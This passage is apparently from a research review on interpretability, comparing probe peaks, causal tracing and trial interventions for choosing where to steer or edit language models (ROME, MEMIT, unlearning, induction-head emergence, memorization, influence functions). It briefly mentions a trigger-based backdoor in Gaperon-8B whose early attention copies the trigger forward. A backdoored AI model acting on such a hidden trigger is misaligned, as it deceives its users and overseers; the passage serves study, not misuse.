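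They explain the fading as self-repair, with later layers correcting the disturbance. The added vector may instead have stayed in the residual stream while the later probes read along other directions. Blocking the later layers' reaction to the push, as Janiak and colleagues did for an attention unit, would help distinguish these explanations. Eight pushes also add up to a larger change than one, so the obvious comparison is with a single push eight times as strong.

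A difference-of-means direction worked at a single layer. A researcher who had tried only the probe's weights might have concluded that steering at one layer would not work in this model. The third view therefore needs a qualification, because a trial is evidence only about the intervention tried. The trial has to match the intended use in direction, strength and number of layers. The same caution applies to editing stored facts, where the intervention changes the weights instead of the activations.

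### Changes that come too late

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of how depth matters in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Paris is part of". At the last token of "Paris", they subtracted a direction for belonging to France and added one for belonging to Germany. They counted the intervention as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

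| Layers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All layers | .56 |
| 1–10 | .40 |
| 12–21 | .04 |
| 21–30 | .002 |

Each of the three ranges contains ten layers, so the number of layers can't explain the decline. Random directions of the same length, applied at all layers, succeeded in about 0.1% of cases.

The likely explanation is that the edit comes too late. It changes the vector at "Paris", but the model gives its answer at the end of the prompt, and by the later layers attention has already carried the information there. Sakata and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, but it fits the backdoor in Gaperon-8B, where attention in the early layers copied the trigger to the last token. One could test the explanation by editing the vector at the end of the prompt in the later layers and checking whether the success rate recovers.

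A probe at "Paris" can't detect this problem, because the information may remain readable there long after the model has copied it elsewhere. The study's directions apparently came from layer 12, where they identified the right category for 75% of the test items, yet editing layers 12 to 21 almost never worked. So for a given layer, the engineer also has to determine which token's information the later layers will use.

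Success also varied between models. For categories of organisms in Qwen3-14B, the directions identified the right category 80% of the time, but the intervention worked only 12% of the time. In Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 90% and 65%.

### The cost of trying every layer

Supporters of the other two views can reply that a full sweep takes a lot of work. Wang and colleagues generated 16,800 texts to cover three emotions and two strengths in one model. Hundia and colleagues used group separation to choose layers and recovered most of the benefit of a full sweep with far fewer runs. Free-form answers also need a judge, which adds to the work. The best layer may also differ between prompts. Nguyen and colleagues describe methods that learn to choose a layer for each input, but one of these must first steer at many candidate layers to get its training data.

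A sweep can also select a layer by chance. Suppose intervening at any of 22 layers would produce the desired answer 80% of the time. With 50 test questions, each measured score has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 22 scores will on average be about 11 points too high. Testing every layer on the same questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

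Hundia and colleagues handled this well by choosing layers and strengths on one set of 50 questions and reporting results on another. This makes the reported score trustworthy, although the chosen layer may still not be the best one. Bourrel and colleagues have weaker evidence. In nine of their 22 follow-up tests, the 95% interval showed a real reduction in errors, but they had selected many of these settings because they looked promising in an earlier search, and they acknowledge that the intervals don't account for that selection.

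The other objection is that a sweep doesn't explain its result, so it's hard to know when the result will stop holding. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the best layer for steering emotions moved from 18 to 20 when Wang and colleagues increased the steering strength by half. In Llama, the best layer from a sweep on sentiment would have been a poor choice for truthfulness. By contrast, someone who knows when attention copies information out of the "Paris" token can predict which layers will fail for similar prompts. This is a good reason to study the mechanism, but finding it usually also takes interventions, such as patching.

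A sweep doesn't have to include every layer, which weakens the objection that trials take too much compute. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, trying seven evenly spaced depths and keeping the best would have achieved, on average, 93% of the best effect among all ten depths, compared with 77% for the probe's peak. The 93% is somewhat inflated, because it uses the same data to choose the depth and to score it. Even so, a coarse sweep followed by a few trials at neighboring layers seems a better use of limited compute than refining a nearly flat probe curve. For sums in Gemma-2-2B, the engineer can try all 26 layers, because each trial needs only one predicted token per prompt. For behaviors that need long answers and a judge, readings are more useful for deciding which layers to try first.

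## Whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit

Probes and the logit lens only read a model's state, and that alone could explain why their peaks often miss the best layer for steering. Causal tracing is a fairer test of the peak rule because it measures the effect of an intervention at each layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a language model recalls facts, then used the results to justify changing a fact by editing the weights of one layer.

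### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the prompt normally and saves the vector for every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses most of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
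3. In the restored run, she adds the same noise but puts back the saved vector at one layer and one token. The later layers compute as usual, and she measures how much of the probability returns.

The recovered probability is called the indirect effect:

IE = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues averaged causal tracing results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject recovered the most at layer 15, 8.7 points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

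They also restored only the output of the MLPs or only that of attention. Restoring one layer's output usually has little effect, so they restored a window of neighboring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

### What a restored vector shows

A layer's vector includes what earlier layers contributed, so its indirect effect is a level, though one measured by intervention. A high value shows that enough information to recover the answer passes through that point in the model. An early vector may restore only the subject's identity, which later layers then use to look up the city.

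In the transmission model, restoring the state at layer i recovers T_i m_i. The difference between neighboring layers is T_i u_i, the effect of what one layer writes. A rise in the tracing curve therefore suggests that the layer computed the information or used attention to move it from another token. A fall suggests that attention has already copied some of the information onward, as it probably had in the late edits at "Paris".

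Meng and colleagues ran a further experiment to distinguish layers that carry information from layers that compute the fact. They restored a vector at the last subject token but fixed the outputs of the later MLPs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring vectors from higher layers kept most of its effect. The early vectors evidently needed the middle MLPs to turn the subject into a fact about it, and the higher-layer vectors already contained the result. Fixing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. This experiment is better evidence than the peak at layer 15 that the middle MLPs recall the fact.

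### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To change a fact, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector, Wk = v. The key identifies the subject, and the value is what the MLP adds to the residual stream about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key k\* by averaging the MLP's internal activation at the subject's last token over texts with different random openings.
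2. Find the value v\* by searching for an MLP output that makes "Paris" likely. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", which helps to preserve its other knowledge of the subject.
3. Change the matrix so that k\* produces v\*:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. The update uses the matrix C, a record of which keys are common in Wikipedia text, to disturb other memories as little as possible.

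Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built of false facts to insert into a model. After editing GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of their paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the old answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

Edits generalized best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and found that edits to late MLPs with low tracing effects worked considerably worse. Tracing averaged over many facts therefore found roughly the right region. But Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, the exact location of the peak wouldn't matter.

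### A test on individual facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether a fact is easiest to edit at the layers where tracing locates it. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT can change facts in GPT-J by editing layers 4 to 9, but the tracing effects of many facts peaked elsewhere, such as at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

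They edited facts at nine layers and computed a rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. To measure the tracing effect, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers and took the highest recovery at any token. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was −.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

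They then used regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the variance must come from failures at layer 28, the last layer. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. The failures at layer 28 are predictable without any measurement, because ROME changes what the MLP adds at the subject's last token, and no attention follows the last layer to carry that change to the end of the prompt. Scores at the other layers were nearly perfect, so there was also almost no variation for tracing to predict.

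Results on paraphrased prompts largely answer this objection. For these prompts, the edit layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to just 30.3%. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with zeroing instead of restoring. Tracing also predicted edit success no better for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

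Perhaps tracing fails only because inserting a false fact is too different from restoring a true one. To find out, Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the problem and three other editing methods. This table shows the share of variance explained for ROME and for fine-tuning five neighboring layers with a limit on how far the weights could move:

| Problem | Goal of the edit | ROME: layer | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning: layer | Fine-tuning: layer and tracing |
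|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Give a new, false answer | .947 | .948 | .775 | .777 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer from the corrupted run | .294 | .310 | .751 | .752 |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer less likely | .857 | .858 | .698 | .700 |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | .880 | .880 | .424 | .436 |
| Fact forcing | Give the right answer despite noise in the subject | .422 | .425 | .634 | **.666** |

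Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing, but it added only 3.2 percentage points. Few people would want to make this kind of edit, and always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results. For fact erasure, where location might seem to matter most, tracing added at most 0.3 points with any method.

Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, and ROME works better at that token than at others. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information, but this doesn't determine where to intervene.

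### The change in tracing effect

Nobody seems to have tested whether the change in tracing effect from one layer to the next shows where to edit. Hase and colleagues came fairly close, because restoring MLP outputs measures roughly what five layers add to the residual stream, rather than everything in it. Their negative result is therefore also some evidence against the increase rule. Subtracting the effects of neighboring windows wouldn't isolate a single layer either. Windows of five centered on layers 10 and 9 share four layers, so the difference mostly compares layer 12 with layer 7.

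*Circuit-Diff* (2026) chooses which layers to edit by comparing two components over the same layers, rather than comparing neighboring layers. It edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where cutting off the MLPs and cutting off attention differ most in their effect on tracing.

Even for a single fact, the peak can move when the prompt is reworded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three wordings of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower put the peak at layers 12, 16 and 20. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) chose layers by the single highest tracing effect and by the highest moving average, and the two sets differed in every case.

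### One layer for all facts

If the best edit layer depends little on the individual fact, a researcher can look for a single layer that suits the whole model. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. For CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, the average rewrite accuracy was 1.000 with a separate layer for each fact and .987 with a single layer. The gap was wider for WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where the averages were .890 and .826. Editing at the layer selected by causal tracing gave .689 on WikiBio.

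A layer chosen by trying edits on 10% of a dataset worked almost as well on the rest as the layer that was best in hindsight. This favors the third view, since a small trial can replace a separate search for each fact. Tracing may not save time, since Datta and colleagues report that it sometimes took about as long as trying edits at every layer, although it chose better layers than random selection.

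They also propose a shortcut, which is to choose the layer where the gradients of the model's loss on the old answer and on the new one have the largest inner product. These gradients show how each loss would respond to small changes in that layer's weights. The shortcut was at least 30 times faster than trying every layer, and on GPT-2 XL its overall scores were on average 1.94% higher than tracing's. The improvement is small, but gradients at least measure the effect of changing weights, which is what an edit does.

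*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) extended the comparison to models that fill in masked tokens in any order. Tracing correctly identified the last subject token as the best position to edit. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the tracing peak, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring the edits directly.

### Why edits work in so many layers

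Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model adds at earlier or later layers. On this account, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. They find this surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right input, and they cite a 2021 study of BERT as evidence that reordering a transformer's layers does great damage. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study for the opposite claim, that reordering layers makes little difference.

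The transmission model makes overriding less surprising. ROME searches for whatever output will produce the new answer, so it can add a large write at a layer that originally wrote little. The edit's success then depends on whether the change reaches the answer, much as it does in steering.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that the old facts survive such edits. In three models, they trained a mask that zeroes a small share of an edited layer's weights, at the same positions for every fact. The mask made the original answer more likely than the new one for 68% to 82% of the edits that weren't in its training data. It couldn't have memorized those answers, so most of the original information must still have been in the model. Their analysis of two of the models indicates that the edit produces an unusually strong signal, which draws attention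 in later layers away from the original fact.

If edits in many different places can override a behavior, a successful edit is weak evidence that the behavior is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (separate attention units within its layers). They first steered the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, using differences of means, which worked far better than steering 16 random heads. Then they trained the best edit they could find for each set. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning attention throughout the model. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective, none of which had high probe accuracy.

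The probes' apparent success therefore depended on a crude intervention, since a difference of means is likely to be noisy where the probe is poor. Wang and Veitch studied only one behavior in one model, but one clear counterexample is enough to undermine the inference that a behavior is located where an edit succeeds.

### Changing an answer and removing a fact

Overriding a fact is enough to correct an outdated answer, but if the information is private or dangerous, someone might still recover it by asking in another way. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that location matters more when the goal is to remove information. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict which sport an athlete plays. They then edited only the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose rapidly (layers 2 to 7 in one model and 2 to 8 in the others),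 which in effect applies the increase rule to a range of layers.

One test was to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. The figures are the share of right answers that remained, so lower is better:

| Weights trained | Original question format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs where probe accuracy rises | .002 | .110 |
| All weights | .000 | .196 |
| All MLPs | .000 | .279 |
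| Components chosen by causal tracing | .201 | .849 |
| Random components | .952 | .822 |

In another test, Guo and colleagues edited models to give false sports for selected athletes, retrained them on the true sports of half of those athletes, and checked whether the models also recovered the true sports of the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information when tracing had chosen which components to edit, compared with about 20% when the edits were to the layers where probe accuracy rose. Guo and colleagues argue that tracing often selects components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, so editing them leaves the fact itself available to other components.

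This is the best evidence so far for intervening where a level rises, but Guo and colleagues didn't try the layers where probe accuracy peaked, so the study doesn't compare the two rules. Training all the weights also came fairly close to the targeted edits on multiple choice, and several untargeted baselines were competitive in the retraining test. For CounterFact, where probes weren't practical, Guo and colleagues chose MLPs by patching the paths into the components that extract the answer. Those edits also held up better under multiple choice, but this result supports choosing by intervention rather than by a rise in a probe curve.

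Hase and colleagues measured mainly whether an edited model gives the new answer, while Guo and colleagues also measured whether the old answer can be recovered. Their results are compatible if an edit at any of many layers can override a fact, but only edits at some layers can remove it.

A firmer test requires knowing where the information is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) controlled the location by training models on the personal details of invented people and letting the training on each group of people change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details in the output but mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient method restricted to the right weights erased the details well and resisted the attacks. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts in this way,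 so the benefit may be smaller in real models. The chosen weights were scattered across all but the last two layers, so no rule for picking a single layer could have found them.

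## Dating a capability by its score or by its fastest rise

Researchers who want to know when a model acquired an ability face the same choice as those who want to know where in the model it is. After testing every checkpoint of a training run, they can date the ability to the first checkpoint that scores above some threshold, the checkpoint with the highest score, or the stretch of training in which the score rose fastest. They can also date it by an internal change, such as the appearance of an attention head that implements it.

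The checkpoint with the highest score is rarely a good date for a capability, because many scores peak at the final checkpoint and noise often determines where the others peak. The other dates are more informative, but they can be far apart and suggest different causes.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. This depends on a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The induction head attends to a token whose record matches the current token, and raises that token's score in the output.

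Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, dated the formation of induction heads in models of many sizes. They measured in-context learning as a model's loss at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, measured in nats. In the larger models, this difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of training.

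They used the increase rule, choosing this window from the derivative of the score. The peak rule would have been useless, because the score hardly changed after the first few percent of training. They also gave the models random sequences repeated twice, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. This prefix-matching score jumped in the same window.

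Two jumps at the same time may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would help with much more than repetition. They therefore intervened in two ways. A one-layer model normally can't form induction heads, so they changed the attention to let each head blend a token's key (the vector by which later tokens find it) with the previous token's key:

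k_j ← s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j-1)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier. In small models without multilayer perceptrons, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. These experiments are much better evidence than the shared date, but Olsson and colleagues couldn't run the ablations on their largest models.

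The date is also less precise for the larger models, which have only about 15 snapshots each, at doubling intervals. In most of them, only one snapshot falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The average can also improve while some predictions get worse. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

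### Onset, slope and final strength

The steepest part of a rise comes after its start, and different features of training can affect each. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, separated the two by fitting connected straight segments to the prefix-matching score, taking the first bend as the onset and the slope of the next segment as the speed of the rise. Most of their models were small two-layer models, each trained on a billion tokens.

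| Change in training | Onset, counted in updates | Slope after onset |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Earlier | No clear change |
| Longer texts | Earlier | Steeper |
| More texts with repeated word pairs | No clear change | Steeper |

Someone who dates induction heads by their onset would therefore look for a cause in the amount of text per update, while someone who studies how steeply they rise would look at how repetitive the text is. The evidence that repetition doesn't affect the onset is weaker than the evidence that it affects the slope, because its correlation with onset was −.64, which was not significant but is not close to zero.

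Final strength may not match either measure. With larger batches, the onset came after fewer updates, but the heads were weaker at the end of the billion training tokens, perhaps because fewer updates remained after the onset.

Aoyama and colleagues summarize the onset in a formula:

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of updates before the onset, B is the number of texts in a batch, C is the number of tokens in each text, and T is a constant of about 574,000. Model size made no significant difference. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed onsets, measured in tokens, correlated at .986.

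By this formula, doubling the batch size makes the onset about 23% earlier in updates but about 55% later in tokens. The choice of axis therefore matters in practice, because a developer who pays for tokens would draw the opposite conclusion from one who counts updates.

A longer context can also delay the onset. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time to emergence grows with the square of the context length in a minimal artificial task. The data may explain the difference from natural text, where longer contexts contain more repeated pairs to learn from. A longer artificial context may only add positions for the head to search.

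The timing seems reproducible. Aoyama and colleagues got similar onsets from three random seeds. Induction heads need other heads that attend to the previous token, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that these appeared at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed of a small Pythia model.

### After the onset

Researchers often use the Pythia family of open models for this work because its developers published 154 checkpoints of each model. These come at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling to 512, then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the onset of induction heads in Pythia at about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that the heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens in most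 of the models. Error in the formula may explain part of the gap, but some gap is expected because the first bend in a curve should come before the heads are plainly visible.

Tigges and colleagues followed several kinds of heads through 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Heads that copy the right name to the output emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in task performance. To complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, another of the tasks, the models use induction heads and successor heads. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a series, such as the days of the week.

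In Pythia-160M, the strength of these heads later changed while task performance stayed roughly stable. One name-copying head took on its function after 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. The main successor head weakened towards the end of training, and another head took over. Path patching (a form of activation patching that follows particular connections) indicated that the model still completed the names by the same sequence of steps.

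The checkpoint at which one head is strongest is therefore a poor estimate of when a model gained an ability. It is also a risky basis for choosing which head to ablate in the final model, because the model may no longer depend on that head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied small models trained on an artificial task. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output hurt performance early in training, but by the end it lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

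Some heads also change their function during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as translating a word. To find function-vector heads, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction. The induction scores of the heads that changed peaked early in training, then fell as their function-vector scores rose.

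The date of in-context learning also depends on how it is measured. Olsson and colleagues compared losses at two positions, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy after ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt this accuracy about as little as removing random heads, provided that the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place. Removing function-vector heads hurt it a lot. The loss difference depended more on induction heads in all but the smallest models. Function-vector heads also emerge later, so the jump at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is probably a better date for the ability to exploit repetition than for the ability to learn a task from examples.

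### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The fastest rise is only worth dating if it isn't an artifact of the metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, raised this objection about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. When p rises evenly from .5 to .9 in steps of .1, the chance of getting five tokens right goes from .03 to .08, .17, .33 and .59, so the exact-match score rises fastest at the end even though per-token accuracy improves steadily.

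More than 92% of the sudden abilities researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice metric that gives each answer full credit or none. Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that some models appeared to score zero because the tests had too few questions. With more questions, even the smaller GPT-3 models scored above chance at arithmetic.

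Later work shows that a better metric doesn't smooth every curve. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The average probability of the right choice, a continuous metric, followed the same pattern. The Brier score, which measures squared errors in the probabilities, improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task. The results are good evidence that the capability has a distinct onset, but not that it jumps suddenly.

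*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that learned addition from different random seeds. Their scores fell into separate clusters even under a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token of the answer. The clusters suggest that an average over seeds can hide abrupt changes in single runs. However, the metric is still nonlinear, so the result doesn't fully answer Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous metrics remove some jumps and leave others.

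The emergence of induction heads remains one of the clearest jumps even on continuous metrics, since the loss difference and the prefix-matching score both rose abruptly. The choice of metric still shifts the date a little. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score, because accuracy improves only when the correct token ranks first, and moving that token from rank 50,257 to rank 2 doesn't change it.

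Widely spaced checkpoints can hide a jump altogether. The original OLMo models' first checkpoint after the start of training came at 4 billion tokens, probably after induction heads form. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, so a change as fast as the one Olsson and colleagues found would take up only about one seventeenth of the gap between two checkpoints.

### What a model encodes and what it outputs

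A test score can also rise late because the model has learned something that it can't yet express. A token's score is h · w, where h is the final vector and w is the token's row in the unembedding, which changes during training too. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the vector, the second from the unembedding, and the third from both changing together. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these terms in *Learning to Read Out*. They gave Pythia-6.9B phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether it preferred "are" to "is". By step 512, a probe on the final vector could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model's answers were still at chance.

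This doesn't prove that the unembedding was limiting the model's performance. He and colleagues also tried the unembeddings from other intermediate checkpoints on the same vectors, and even the best stayed at chance, so the vectors themselves apparently still had to change. The evidence that the unembedding was a limit is stronger for ordinary next-token prediction in Pythia-1B, where using the unembedding from step 1,000 lowered the loss of the step-256 vectors by 1.50 nats.

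To see how the unembedding develops, He and colleagues described its rows at 32 checkpoints as combinations of shared directions, or features. They dated the features by when each was strongest and by when their strengths changed most. The second method resembles the increase rule but counts losses as well as gains. In the three Pythia models they studied, a combined measure of change was highest between steps 512 and about 1,600, roughly when induction heads form. The features peaked at very different times. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, some peaked early and faded, while others persisted or emerged late.

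The early peaks depended heavily on the choice of checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and decayed, but only 0.02% did so when the analysis started at step 256.

He and colleagues then trained models with 31 million parameters, multiplying the learning rate of the unembedding alone by 0.25, 1 or 4. The median feature peaked at step 128, 64 and 32 respectively. The highest rate also gave a much lower loss early on, but the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Each setting had only one run, and the unembedding makes up an unusually large share of such small models. Still, an early date for an ability may partly reflect how fast the unembedding learns. Checking this with a probe on the same checkpoints takes little compute.

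Other groups follow features in the activations instead. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features begin to form around one point in training and that more complex ones form later. A single date for when the model learned concepts would therefore miss the complex ones. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, also report clear thresholds in training time for features that represent categories of knowledge.

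### Separating the effect of a batch from general improvement

None of these dates shows which training data caused a rise. When a model predicts a batch of texts better after training on it, part of the gain comes from that batch and part comes from the other batches since the previous checkpoint, which improved the model's prediction of text in general. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) separates these two effects with difference-in-differences, a method from economics.

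They define memorization as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that same text. Measuring it directly would require a second model that had never trained on the text but was otherwise the same. Instead, they compare the batch with held-out texts that the model never trains on:

effect = (trained after − trained before) − (held-out after − held-out before)

Each term is an average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a whole text. "Before" is the last checkpoint before the model trains on the batch, and "after" can be any later checkpoint. Here is an invented example:

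| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch the model trained on | −5,100 | −5,000 | +100 |
| Held-out texts | −5,150 | −5,080 | +70 |
| Difference | 50 | 80 | **30** |

The batch improved by 100, but the held-out texts improved by 70 without any training on them, so only 30 is due to the batch. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give 80, which is also too high, because the batch was already easier by 50. Subtracting the held-out texts' improvement from the batch's removes both the general improvement and the initial gap.

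The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that if the model had not trained on the batch, the batch's average log-likelihood would have changed by as much as the held-out texts' did. The second, no anticipation, is that training on the batch has no effect before it happens.

Both assumptions are plausible when the developer shuffles the data. Parallel trends could fail if the data came in blocks by subject. In a long block of computer code, training on neighboring batches would improve the model's performance on a batch in the middle, but its performance on held-out texts on mixed subjects wouldn't improve as much.

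Comparing the two groups only afterwards requires the stronger assumption that they come from the same distribution. This assumption can fail, for example if developers remove duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data. Difference-in-differences also usually has less variance, because it measures the same texts twice.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on deduplicated data. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers treated all the batches between two consecutive checkpoints as one group and sampled 100 texts from each group. They compared these with 2,000 held-out texts over the first pass through the data, which lasted about 95,000 steps.

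The effect at the first checkpoint after a model trained on a text was larger early in the run and tended to follow the learning rate. This measurement probably understates the immediate effect, since the model may have trained on the text as many as 999 steps before the checkpoint and forgotten some of it. The effect then faded and leveled off about 25,000 steps later. Larger models retained more, and the smallest retained nothing detectable.

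The batches with the largest immediate effect were mostly early ones. By the end of the first pass, however, many groups no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the model remembered the last groups best. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates at a high learning rate overwrite what the model learned before, while the smaller updates near the end preserve more of it. An earlier analysis of Pythia had found no effect of a text's position in training, and they attribute the disagreement to differences in metrics and statistics.

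In this design, an increment can be interpreted as a causal effect because each batch has its own outcome, the model's ability to predict that batch, and the held-out texts can be used to estimate how that ability would have changed without training on the batch. This doesn't work for induction heads, because repeated patterns occur throughout ordinary text, and a head that learns from one batch improves predictions on all the others, including the held-out texts. Subtracting the held-out improvement would then remove the effect the researcher wanted to measure. Finding out what caused a general ability requires a second training run with different data or settings, as in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments.

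## Tracing a behavior to training examples: the final model or the whole run

The engineer could also ask which training examples taught Gemma to add. Influence functions estimate each example's effect from the finished model alone, while methods such as TracIn add up its effects over the whole run. The results can differ because an example can have a large effect when the model trains on it and almost none by the end.

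### Scoring examples at the final weights

An influence function estimates how some output would change if one training example counted slightly more in the training loss:

IF(i) = −∇φ(w\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(w\*)

Here φ is the output of interest, usually the loss on a test prompt, ℓ_i is the loss on training example i, and w\* is the final weights. The gradients (∇) show how φ and ℓ_i respond to small changes in the weights. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction around w\*. If φ is a loss, a negative score means the example helps, because giving it more weight would lower the loss on the test prompt.

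The inverse of H converts a gradient into a shift in the weights. A gradient of 1 shifts the minimum of the loss by 0.1 in a direction where the curvature is 10, but by 10 where the curvature is 0.1. Directions with low curvature therefore have a large effect on the scores.

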